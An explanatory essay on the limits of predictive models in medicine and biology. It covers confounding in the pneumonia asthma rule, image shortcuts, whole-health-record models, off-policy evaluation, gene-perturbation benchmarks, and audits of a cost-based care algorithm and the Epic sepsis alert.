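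The rule-learning program also produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural network, recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, so they seek help early, and hospitals usually admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. Prompt treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

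The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide admissions would be dangerous, because sending these patients home would take away the care that kept their risk low. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths would be right to use the same pattern. The doctors' explanation came from experience, and the data could not have confirmed the part about home treatment, since all 14,199 patients in the database had been in hospital.

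The researchers knew about this gap. Cooper and colleagues state that they assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) note the same limitation in their paper on the rule-learning program, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, and planned to check the assumption on data that included outpatients. The assumption was probably false for people with asthma.

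Ambrosino and colleagues also show why a heavy penalty for dangerous errors doesn't help here. The project's doctors wanted the death rate among patients labelled "low risk" to be no more than about 1%. The program met this target when wrong "low risk" labels were penalized 30 times as heavily as wrong "high risk" labels. Of the 1,521 test patients it then labelled low risk, 15 died. But a "low risk" label counted as wrong only if the patient died in hospital, so the label counted as correct for a patient with asthma who survived because of intensive care, however badly she would have done at home.

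More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped either. Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of different sizes and found little improvement beyond about 3,000 patients.

The database had another flaw that a test on held-back patients could not reveal. It recorded each patient's most abnormal clinical findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. If a patient's blood pressure collapsed on the second day, the model's data included that reading, but a doctor deciding on the first day whether to admit the patient would not have it.

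### Why the team rejected the neural network

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural network was much more accurate than logistic regression on one of the project's datasets, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, its AUC was only about 0.02 higher. The team still decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

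The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But they worried that nobody could tell what else the network had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

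Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a model that is easier to inspect. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of features. A doctor can look at every term as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a more opaque method that combines many decision trees. On these data, at least, making the model readable didn't cost any accuracy.

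The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He suspects that these patients, too, got faster and more aggressive care. Nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program produced no rules about these patients. Caruana believes that the neural network had also learned the patterns. Nobody has shown this, but the discovery supports the team's decision, because they had worried about errors they hadn't found.

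The graphs also showed how staff had kept the records. Patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, because the database used zero for both normal and missing values.

Reading a model helps only if the reader can recognise a mistake. Any doctor would question the asthma rule, but other patterns are harder to judge. The model's estimate of risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an artefact of the model. Readers can't tell from a graph whether a pattern comes from the disease or from the care patients received. Reading also becomes impractical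 as models grow. Caruana and colleagues had another model that predicted readmission to hospital from almost 4,000 features, and they examined the main reasons for its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model.

Deleting the suspicious column does not solve the problem, as Caruana warns, because other columns can contain some of the same information. The pneumonia data also include wheezing, for instance, so a model without the asthma column might still give some asthmatic patients a low risk, and it would be harder to see why.

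### Shortcuts in medical images

An image has no columns to inspect, so it is harder to find out what a model relies on. The model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't connected to it in the way the task requires. On a chest X-ray, the shortcut could be a marking the hospital adds to its films. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) cites covid-19 models that identified features such as the patient's position instead of signs of the disease.

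A patient's position in an X-ray can be a very good clue to whether they have covid-19. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 X-rays from people with the disease and 1,000 from people without it, 90% of the first group are lying down because they are too ill to stand, compared with 10% of the second. A model that uses only position is right 90% of the time, and does equally well on images held back at random from the collection. At a walk-in clinic where everyone stands for their X-ray, it will miss every case.

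Like the missing kidney test, the patient's position reflects a judgement staff have already made about how ill they are. Position is a real clue to illness, but it gives the doctor no information she didn't have when she ordered the X-ray.

A larger network could presumably learn to read the lungs as well, but its answers might not change. If signs in the lungs are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the errors from position, then position multiplies or divides the odds of disease by 9, while the lungs multiply or divide them by 4. Position outweighs the lungs whenever the two disagree, so the best possible yes-or-no answer on the training data is always the one that position suggests. At the walk-in clinic, a patient with clear signs in the lungs would get odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%, and the model would classify her as healthy.

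The larger network would still have the advantage of giving a patient without signs in the lungs a probability of only about 3%. A clinic could therefore lower the threshold for a positive result, but only if it noticed the problem. Greater capacity does not by itself stop the network from relying on the shortcut, because the shortcut is the better clue in the training data.

The problem is worse if the positive and negative images come from different hospitals. Any marking, type of scanner or way of cropping that is specific to one hospital then reveals the correct label. In principle, a model could classify every training image correctly without using any information from the lungs.

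Testing at a new hospital can expose a shortcut of this kind. If accuracy falls sharply, the model probably relied on something specific to the hospitals it was trained on, although differences between the patients can also lower accuracy. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the model uses no shortcut, because hospitals share many practices. For example, a model that relies on the patient's position will pass at any hospital where the sickest patients lie down for their X-rays.

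### Models trained on whole health records

Some recent models predict much more than one disease. They treat a person's medical history as a sequence of events, the way a language model treats text as a sequence of word fragments, and learn to predict what comes next.

One of these is Delphi-2M, described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large research study of British adults. Each person's history lists their diagnoses and the age at which each was first recorded, along with sex, weight, smoking and drinking. The model has 2.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. From a partial history, it calculates a rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death.

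These rates determine both what happens next and when. If λᵢ is the rate of event i, then

P(next event is i) = λᵢ / Σλⱼ, average wait = 1 / Σλⱼ

For example, if a woman's rate for diabetes is 0.01 a year and all her rates add up to 0.2, the average wait for her next event is five years, and there is a 5% chance that it will be diabetes. The program uses these rates to draw an event and a date at random, adds them to her history, and repeats the process to simulate the rest of her life.

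Delphi-2M's average AUC across diseases was about 0.76 for the next event and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as established risk scores, but it predicted diabetes less well than the HbA1c blood test alone. Shmatko and colleagues also simulated people's lives from the age of 60 and compared them with what happened. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for a method that used only age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% of the model's were correct. Chance plays a large part in a person's health, so the simulations are more useful for estimating how common a disease will be in a group than for predicting what will happen to one person.

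### What the whole-record models learned about record-keeping

Shmatko and colleagues found several biases in their own model. UK Biobank recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70, and people had to be alive to join. The data therefore contain no deaths before recruitment, and they underrepresent diseases that often kill people young. The recorded death rate jumps from zero at recruitment, and a model can wrongly attribute the jump to something measured that day. Participants are also richer, better educated and more often white than the British population.

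Another artefact comes from combining sources. Some participants' histories include hospital records, others include records from a general practitioner, and some rely more on self-reports. When a source is missing, the diagnoses that appear mainly in that source tend to be missing too. Delphi-2M learned this pattern. It predicts diseases found only in hospital records at about ten times the rate for people who already have another hospital record as for people who don't. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the rate is eight times higher.

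Part of that difference must be real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker on average. Shmatko and colleagues accept this but conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete data. As a result, a person whose hospital records were never linked may appear healthier than she is.

Shmatko and colleagues also tested Delphi-2M on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. The average AUC fell slightly, from 0.69 in a comparable British test to 0.67, even though the Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. This is good evidence that most of what the model learned applies beyond UK Biobank, but much weaker evidence about the effects of treatment, because Danish doctors also treat the patients they consider to be at high risk. A pattern like the asthma rule could therefore hold in both countries and pass the test. They caution against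 reading the model's associations as causes that someone could use to change a patient's future.

Artefacts can also spread from one model to another. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second model entirely on lives simulated by the first, as a way to protect privacy, and its average AUC on real people was 0.74. The simulated lives evidently preserve most of the useful patterns in the data, and probably many of the artefacts as well. A researcher who has only the simulated data can't check the original records to tell which are which.

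Comet, a family of models from the medical software company Epic, is far larger. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained it on 115 billion events from 118 million patients, and the largest version has a billion parameters. The events include laboratory results, medication orders and procedures as well as diagnoses. To estimate the risk of an event, the model simulates a patient's future many times and counts how often the event occurs. If a stroke occurs in 3 of 25 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 12%.

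Waxler and colleagues, many of whom work for Epic, tested Comet on 78 tasks. It generally matched or beat models trained for a single task, and its predictions of how often patients would visit a doctor or hospital were well calibrated. It did worse than the single-task models at predicting complications in patients treated for high cholesterol and similar conditions, and the researchers don't know why.

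Performance improved steadily with model size, which shows that larger models are better at predicting health records, which reflect the habits of the people who write them. If a gap in the records helps to predict the next entry, training favours using it whatever the model's size. Better scores on records from the same source therefore can't show that a model has stopped relying on artefacts. In *Why Zero Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky*, Bedi, Fries and Shah recommend checking whether these models use administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, and testing them on very different populations without retraining.

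Comet's simulated futures include medication orders and procedures, so its estimates, like QRISK3's, are of risk under current care. A low estimate is therefore not a reason to withhold treatment.

Comparisons between treatments using such a model would be confounded. If a doctor added insulin to one copy of a patient's record and a milder diabetes drug to another to choose between them, the simulated futures would partly reflect doctors' tendency to give insulin to patients with more advanced disease. Comet's access to past laboratory results should remove some of this confounding, but not the part that comes from what a doctor noticed and didn't record.

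These uses are not far off. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* that researchers at participating health systems would be able to explore Comet from February 2026. In March, Epic (2026) said that Curiosity, a family of models trained on records from the same database, supports uses from personalised care to planning hospital resources.

### Learning treatments from other people's decisions

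Some systems recommend treatment directly. The simplest way to build one is to train it to imitate doctors, but then it also copies their habits. Zhu and colleagues note that models for planning radiotherapy often learn an institution's preferences instead of the best treatment. To improve on doctors, a system has to learn from the records which decisions led to better outcomes.

The best-known attempt is the "AI Clinician" of 2018, which learned from intensive-care records to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such systems use reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, such as survival. A reinforcement learner normally tries out actions and learns from the results, but these systems have only the results of what doctors did, so their developers must estimate how patients would fare under a policy that nobody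 has followed.

One standard method looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and gives them extra weight to make up for those whose doctors did something else. For n patients, the estimated value is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Rᵢ is the outcome for patient i, say 1 for survival and 0 for death. At each decision t, the patient's recorded condition was sₜ and the doctor chose action aₜ. π is the probability that the new policy would choose that action for a patient in that condition, and b is the probability that doctors would. If the policy recommends only one action for each condition, a patient who ever received a different one gets a weight of zero.

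When a treatment policy is tested on past records, the number of patients whose treatment matched it throughout falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose doctors agree with the policy half the time and each patient needs ten decisions. Only about one patient in 1,024 received the recommended treatment throughout, so a database of 10,000 patients contains about ten matches, each representing 1,024 patients. If nine of the ten survived, the 95% interval for the policy's survival rate would run from about 55% to almost 100%. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, about 1,070 patients would match. Records are therefore much more useful for evaluating small changes to current practice than large ones, but a developer who wants to save many lives will be most interested in large changes.

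This problem is worst for patients with long illnesses. Half of the patients with one treatment decision were treated as the policy would have treated them, but almost none of those with ten decisions were, so the estimate for the most complicated cases can depend on one or two people. A developer who tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate will also tend to overestimate how well it works, an effect called the optimiser's curse.

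Even with plenty of matching patients, the estimate can be wrong, because the weights correct only for what is in the record. The drug example from the first section shows this. Doctors treated 1,000 of 2,000 patients, mostly the severe cases, and 130 of the 1,000 untreated patients died. Consider a policy of treating no one. If severity isn't recorded, each untreated patient had a one-in-two chance of going untreated and gets a weight of 2. The estimated death rate is

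(2 × 130) / 2,000 = 13%

which is too low by almost half. If severity is recorded, the 100 untreated severe patients get a weight of 10, because doctors left only a tenth of severe cases untreated, and the 900 untreated mild patients get a weight of 1/0.9. Of these patients, 40 and 90 died, so the estimate becomes

(10 × 40 + 90/0.9) / 2,000 = 25%

which is correct. The formula and the patients are the same in both calculations, and nothing in the first one would warn the developer that a variable is missing.

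The same problem affects comparisons between patients who received roughly the recommended dose and those who received much more or less, because doctors in intensive care often raise the dose when a patient isn't responding.

### What happens when doctors follow the model

Each of these studies uses outcomes that had already happened under someone else's decisions. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts those outcomes, or estimate how a new policy would have changed them, but they can't observe what would happen to a patient whose doctor followed the model. Baydili and colleagues similarly argue that a diagnostic model's high accuracy on past data does not establish that it is useful.

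Cooper and colleagues considered how to test whether the pneumonia model was useful. The most informative experiment would assign patients at random to hospital or home, but they rejected it as unethical because some very ill people would end up at home. They suggested randomising the clinicians instead, so that only some could see the model's predictions when deciding whom to admit. The model would have proved useful if those clinicians sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the others. Doctors in such a trial could still overrule the model, and most would presumably admit a patient with asthma whatever risk it predicted.

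A trial like this tests the average effect, so it could miss harm to a small group. Suppose 4,000 patients take part and 5% of them have asthma, or about 100 in each half of the trial. If the model's advice doubled their death rate from 5% to 10%, about ten asthmatic patients in the model's group would die instead of five. A difference that small could easily be chance, and a modest benefit to the other 1,900 patients in the group would outweigh it in the overall result. The researchers would have to know in advance that asthma was worth checking.

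## Tests on predicting how cells respond

Biologists can switch off a gene in thousands of cells and measure what happens, which directly tests whether a model of biology can predict the effects of an intervention. This kind of test isn't possible in every field, since nobody can send asthmatic patients home just to find out whether a model is right about them.

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it, so counting the copies shows how active each gene is. Several groups have trained foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, on such counts from millions of cells. Most of those cells came from unaltered tissues. Researchers hope such a "virtual cell" could predict the effect of a new drug or genetic change. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, writes in its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that about 90% of drugs fail in clinical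 trials, and that an accurate model could help researchers find better ones.

### The additive baseline

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a cell, such as turning a gene up or down. The researchers used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then tested how well they predicted gene activity for the other 62 pairs.

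For comparison, they used an additive baseline, which assumes that the effects of two changes simply add up:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

Activity is measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a step of 1 means a doubling, and a gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 6 when A is up and 7 when B is up. The baseline predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 for the pair. If A doubles the gene's activity and B quadruples it, both together should multiply it by eight. The baseline uses no biological knowledge and no data on pairs from the training set.

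All seven models had larger errors than this baseline. Other error measures and other selections of genes gave the same overall result.

The baseline is hard to beat because effects usually add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear departures from additivity in only 5,035 of 124,000 cases, or about 4%. A better model should be most useful in those cases. In the example, a measured activity of 7 would mean that the two changes partly cancel out, and 9 would mean that they reinforce each other.

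The researchers therefore checked whether the models' largest departures from additivity matched real ones. None of the models did better than a baseline that predicts no change. That baseline departs most from additivity where the two single effects are large, and in those cases the combined effect is often smaller than their sum. The models rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and when they did they were usually wrong. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction regardless of which genes the biologists had turned up.

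### Genes that nobody had altered before

A harder task is to predict what happens when biologists turn down a gene that they never altered in the training data. The additive baseline can't be used here because the training data has no measured effect of that gene to add, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two other baselines. One always predicts the average result of the changes in the training data, and the other is a simple linear model. None of the deep learning models they tested on this task consistently beat either baseline.

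The same linear model did consistently perform best when it was given data on how altering each gene had affected a different cell line. It benefited much less from what scGPT and scFoundation had learned from millions of cells. This fits the difference between predicting and intervening, because data on unaltered cells show which genes tend to be active together but often not which gene drives which.

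The comparison used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and the developers of Geneformer, scBERT and UCE hadn't designed them for this task. But the researchers invited the developers of all the models to check their code, and other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a paper from the drug company Pfizer, also found a simple baseline that beat the leading deep learning models. *Systema* compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the averages did about as well.

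Earlier papers had reported better results, partly because they used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with a no-change prediction, a model that spreads effects through an inferred network of genes, and CPA, whose developers never intended it to predict the effects of altering new genes.

### Why predicting the average scores well

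The average's strong results may reflect the scoring method more than the quality of the models. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diversity by Design* that the usual measures reward models for ignoring which gene was altered.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 genes, every alteration stresses the cell, which raises the expression of the same 100 genes by 1 unit. Each alteration also raises five other genes, specific to that alteration, by 1 unit. A model that always predicts the average response gets the 100 stress genes right and misses the five specific ones, yet its predicted changes have a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones and a mean squared error of 0.005. A second model finds all five specific genes but is off by 0.1 on every gene, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It scores worse on both measures, with a correlation of 0.95 and a mean squared error of 0.01.

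Only the noisy model is any use for choosing between alterations, because the average is the same for all of them.

Mejia and colleagues make two corrections. They measure changes from the average altered cell instead of the untreated cell, which removes the shared stress response. They also weight the errors:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the measured activity of gene i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for genes that respond distinctively to that alteration. If the five genes in the example share all the weight, the average has an error of 1 and the noisy model an error of 0.01.

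Another test of the measures used real data, splitting the cells with each alteration into two halves and using one half to predict the other. This amounts to repeating the experiment, so it should beat any uninformative prediction. In one large dataset, it ranked last on the ordinary error measure, because each half had only 32 cells and the results were noisy, but first on the weighted measure.

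Training with the weighted error also helped, raising GEARS's median score on pairs of genes from −0.068 to 0.555. On this scale, 1 is perfect and the average cannot score above 0. The gain was smaller for genes not altered in the training data, where GEARS overtook the average when scored only on the 5% of alterations that affected the most genes.

A follow-up by the same group, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, covers 14 datasets and 13 measures. On the better-calibrated measures, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and linear models, but they beat the additive baseline only "in some cases". Most of the group work at Shift Bioscience, a company in Cambridge, England.

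This reply shows that scoring worse than a prediction of the average on an ordinary measure is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing. It explains less of the results for pairs, because the additive baseline makes a different prediction for each pair and so gains little from measures that reward predicting the average. Beating an uninformative baseline is also a low standard for a model meant to replace an experiment.

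The new measures also have weaknesses. Their weights depend on the measured response, so a gene that didn't respond counts for almost nothing, and a model loses few points for wrongly predicting a large change in it. If that change looked like a dangerous side effect, a laboratory might drop a good drug. *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a talk by Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), makes a similar objection to scoring only the most affected genes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, considers the dispute unsettled and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use.

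### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute held a public competition, and more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. The institute had produced new data by turning down 300 genes across about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. It gave teams the results for some of the genes and asked them to predict the rest.

According to Arc Institute, the models did not consistently beat naive baselines on all measures, and almost all had a larger average error than the baseline. The winning team combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data.

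The scoring encouraged teams to exaggerate. Lapierre explains in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that one measure checked only whether a prediction was closer to the right gene's result than to other genes' results. Suppose altering gene A raises some activity by 2 and altering gene B raises it by 1. For gene A, the correct prediction of 2 and an exaggerated prediction of 20 are both 1 unit closer to A's result than to B's. A cautious prediction of 1.6 is only 0.2 closer, so guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

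The average error should have penalised such guesses, but a team that did worse than the baseline on that measure scored zero for it, however bad its predictions were. The winner had the lowest average error among the top ten, and it was still more than 37 times the baseline's.

Simple methods did well. Lapierre came 38th with a form of regression, and Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a model from 1970 came 15th. The only information that substantially improved Lapierre's predictions was how similar the effects of two genes had been in earlier experiments. If turning down gene A and turning down gene B had similar effects in other cells, they probably will in stem cells too. This inference fails when a gene behaves differently in stem cells, and he doubts that any method yet deals well with such genes.

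The next competition, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), asked teams to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines, given only measurements of the unaltered cells. The institute supplied no training set, so teams had to find their own data. It scored them on six measures to make exaggeration less rewarding.

Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, has announced that it won against about 1,500 competitors. Its model used the company's growing collection of gene-alteration experiments, covering more than 200 cell lines. The announcement compares the model with other entries but not with a simple baseline, so it is hard to tell how close the predictions were to replacing an experiment.

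### High correlations and the wrong genes

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on cell lines, donors, genes, drugs and studies absent from the training data. Three were baselines. The simplest, Linear Additive, learns a fixed shift for each intervention and adds it to the activity of the untreated cells. Latent Additive does something similar with compressed descriptions of the cell and the intervention, and Decoder Only predicts from the intervention alone. The nine models did not include any of the five foundation models from the 2025 comparison.

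No model was best at everything:

| New in the test | What the ranking measured | Highest-ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donors | Six measures combined | Linear Additive (baseline) |
| Drugs | Six measures combined | Latent Additive (baseline) |
| Cell lines | Finding the affected genes | PRNet |
| Cell lines | Predicting activity levels | BioLORD |
| Cell lines and donors | Both of these combined | CPA and BioLORD, ahead of Linear Additive |

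Models with high overall scores often made serious errors. In one test, the models predicted how immune cells from a new donor would respond to interferon, a protein that helps to fight viruses. All nine models' predictions had correlations above 0.9 with the measured changes, but only about 35% of the 50 genes they ranked as most affected were right. A model could achieve a high correlation by predicting the usual response, because every donor's cells received the same treatment.

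The models also did worse when Mao and colleagues tested them on cell lines that were less like the training ones. The models found 21% fewer of the most affected genes, but the correlation fell by only 3%, so someone who looked only at the correlation would barely notice the difference.

For pairs of genes, the models got the direction of the largest real effects wrong about 23% of the time when both genes had appeared in the training data, 29% when one had, and 36% when neither had.

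The results for new drugs are the most worrying for anyone choosing a dose. When the test drugs had different core structures from the training drugs, CPA and Latent Additive got the direction of change right about 81% of the time, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the real size. Linear Additive got the overall size about right, but it got the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

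More data didn't always help. Mao and colleagues trained models on several studies of the same leukaemia cell line and tested them on another study of that line. Adding one dataset improved all six measures on average, but adding another from the same original study made all six worse.

### Using a virtual cell to choose experiments

Companies already offer such models for simulating interventions. In August 2026, GenBio AI released a preview of AIDO Cell, which it calls a world model of the human cell. A user can knock out a gene or add a drug and follow the simulated effects. The company reports that the model reproduced how imatinib works in leukaemia cells. Imatinib is one of the best-understood cancer drugs, so this result is weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of drugs whose effects are still unknown.

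An unreliable model can still be useful for deciding what to test. If one candidate drug in 100 works and a model can produce a shortlist in which one in 20 works, a laboratory will need about a fifth as many experiments to find one that works. The candidates that the model ranks highest will tend to do worse than it predicts, because of the optimiser's curse, but the laboratory will find this out as long as researchers test them instead of trusting the model.

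The results also suggest collecting data from experiments that alter cells, which supply some of the information missing from data on unaltered cells. A model trained only on unaltered cells can describe them very well and still be poor at predicting the effects of interventions, just as the orbit network predicted planets' positions without learning the force on them. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announces $1.8 billion in funding, data and technology for an open resource that will include responses to interventions in many more cell types.

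## Medical systems in use: audits, trials and surveys

A laboratory can check a virtual cell's prediction before anyone relies on it, but hospitals already use predictive models to decide which patients get extra help and which ones a doctor should see first. An audit compares a model's output with what was true of the patients, and finds only the failures someone thought to check for. A trial compares care with and without the system, which measures the average benefit but can miss rare harm. Surveys record what hospitals and clinicians say they do.

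### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems use an algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used of these algorithms. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a risk score in the 97th percentile or above automatically identified a patient for the programme. A score from the 55th to the 96th percentile flagged the patient for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctor said.

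Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the algorithm was designed to predict the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was about $1,800 a year for people with the same number of chronic conditions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

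Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who has trouble getting to a doctor, costs $8,200. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will score the second patient lower, and a programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000 will leave her out. Kusner and Loftus, in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), recommend that developers work out how access to care affects costs, and how it differs between ethnic groups, even if the data don't record it.

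The 46.5% figure is a calculation, since nobody enrolled patients using a corrected score to test it. The bias itself is well established. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the developer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among the Black patients.

Few outsiders can do an audit like this. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, and that without the training data and the prediction target, researchers can only guess why a disparity arises. They also cite an industry estimate that such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

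### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Epic, which developed Comet, also supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. It released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

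Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given most of the flagged patients with sepsis antibiotics in time, which left 183 whom the alert could have helped. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That last point is fair, because earlier treatment for even some of those patients could have saved lives. But a higher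 threshold would have missed more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

The two AUCs differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Singh argues that Epic's definition isn't the one that matters to patients, but he doesn't say that its analysis was wrong.

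A later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), shows how much the timing matters:

| Scores included | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| From the whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| From before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| From before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The last figure is barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that some of the model's data reflect clinicians' concern about sepsis, since staff order blood cultures and antibiotics for patients who already look septic. As with a patient's position on a chest X-ray, the doctor already knows what the model has detected. Part of the fall is to be expected from any model, though, because sepsis is harder to predict earlier.

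Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, where good warnings are presumably most valuable.

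Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted, depending on the site.

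Epic seems to have fixed much of the problem, but false alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report somewhat less encouraging results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the new version at nine hospitals in Massachusetts without showing its scores to staff. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. It was also 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure is higher partly because 68% of all patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis.

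Sepsis-3, as applied to hospital records, also misses some cases, because it counts a patient as a case only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as healthy, and any warning the model gave about her counts as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out cases that never received treatment. They also note that an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates at their sites didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

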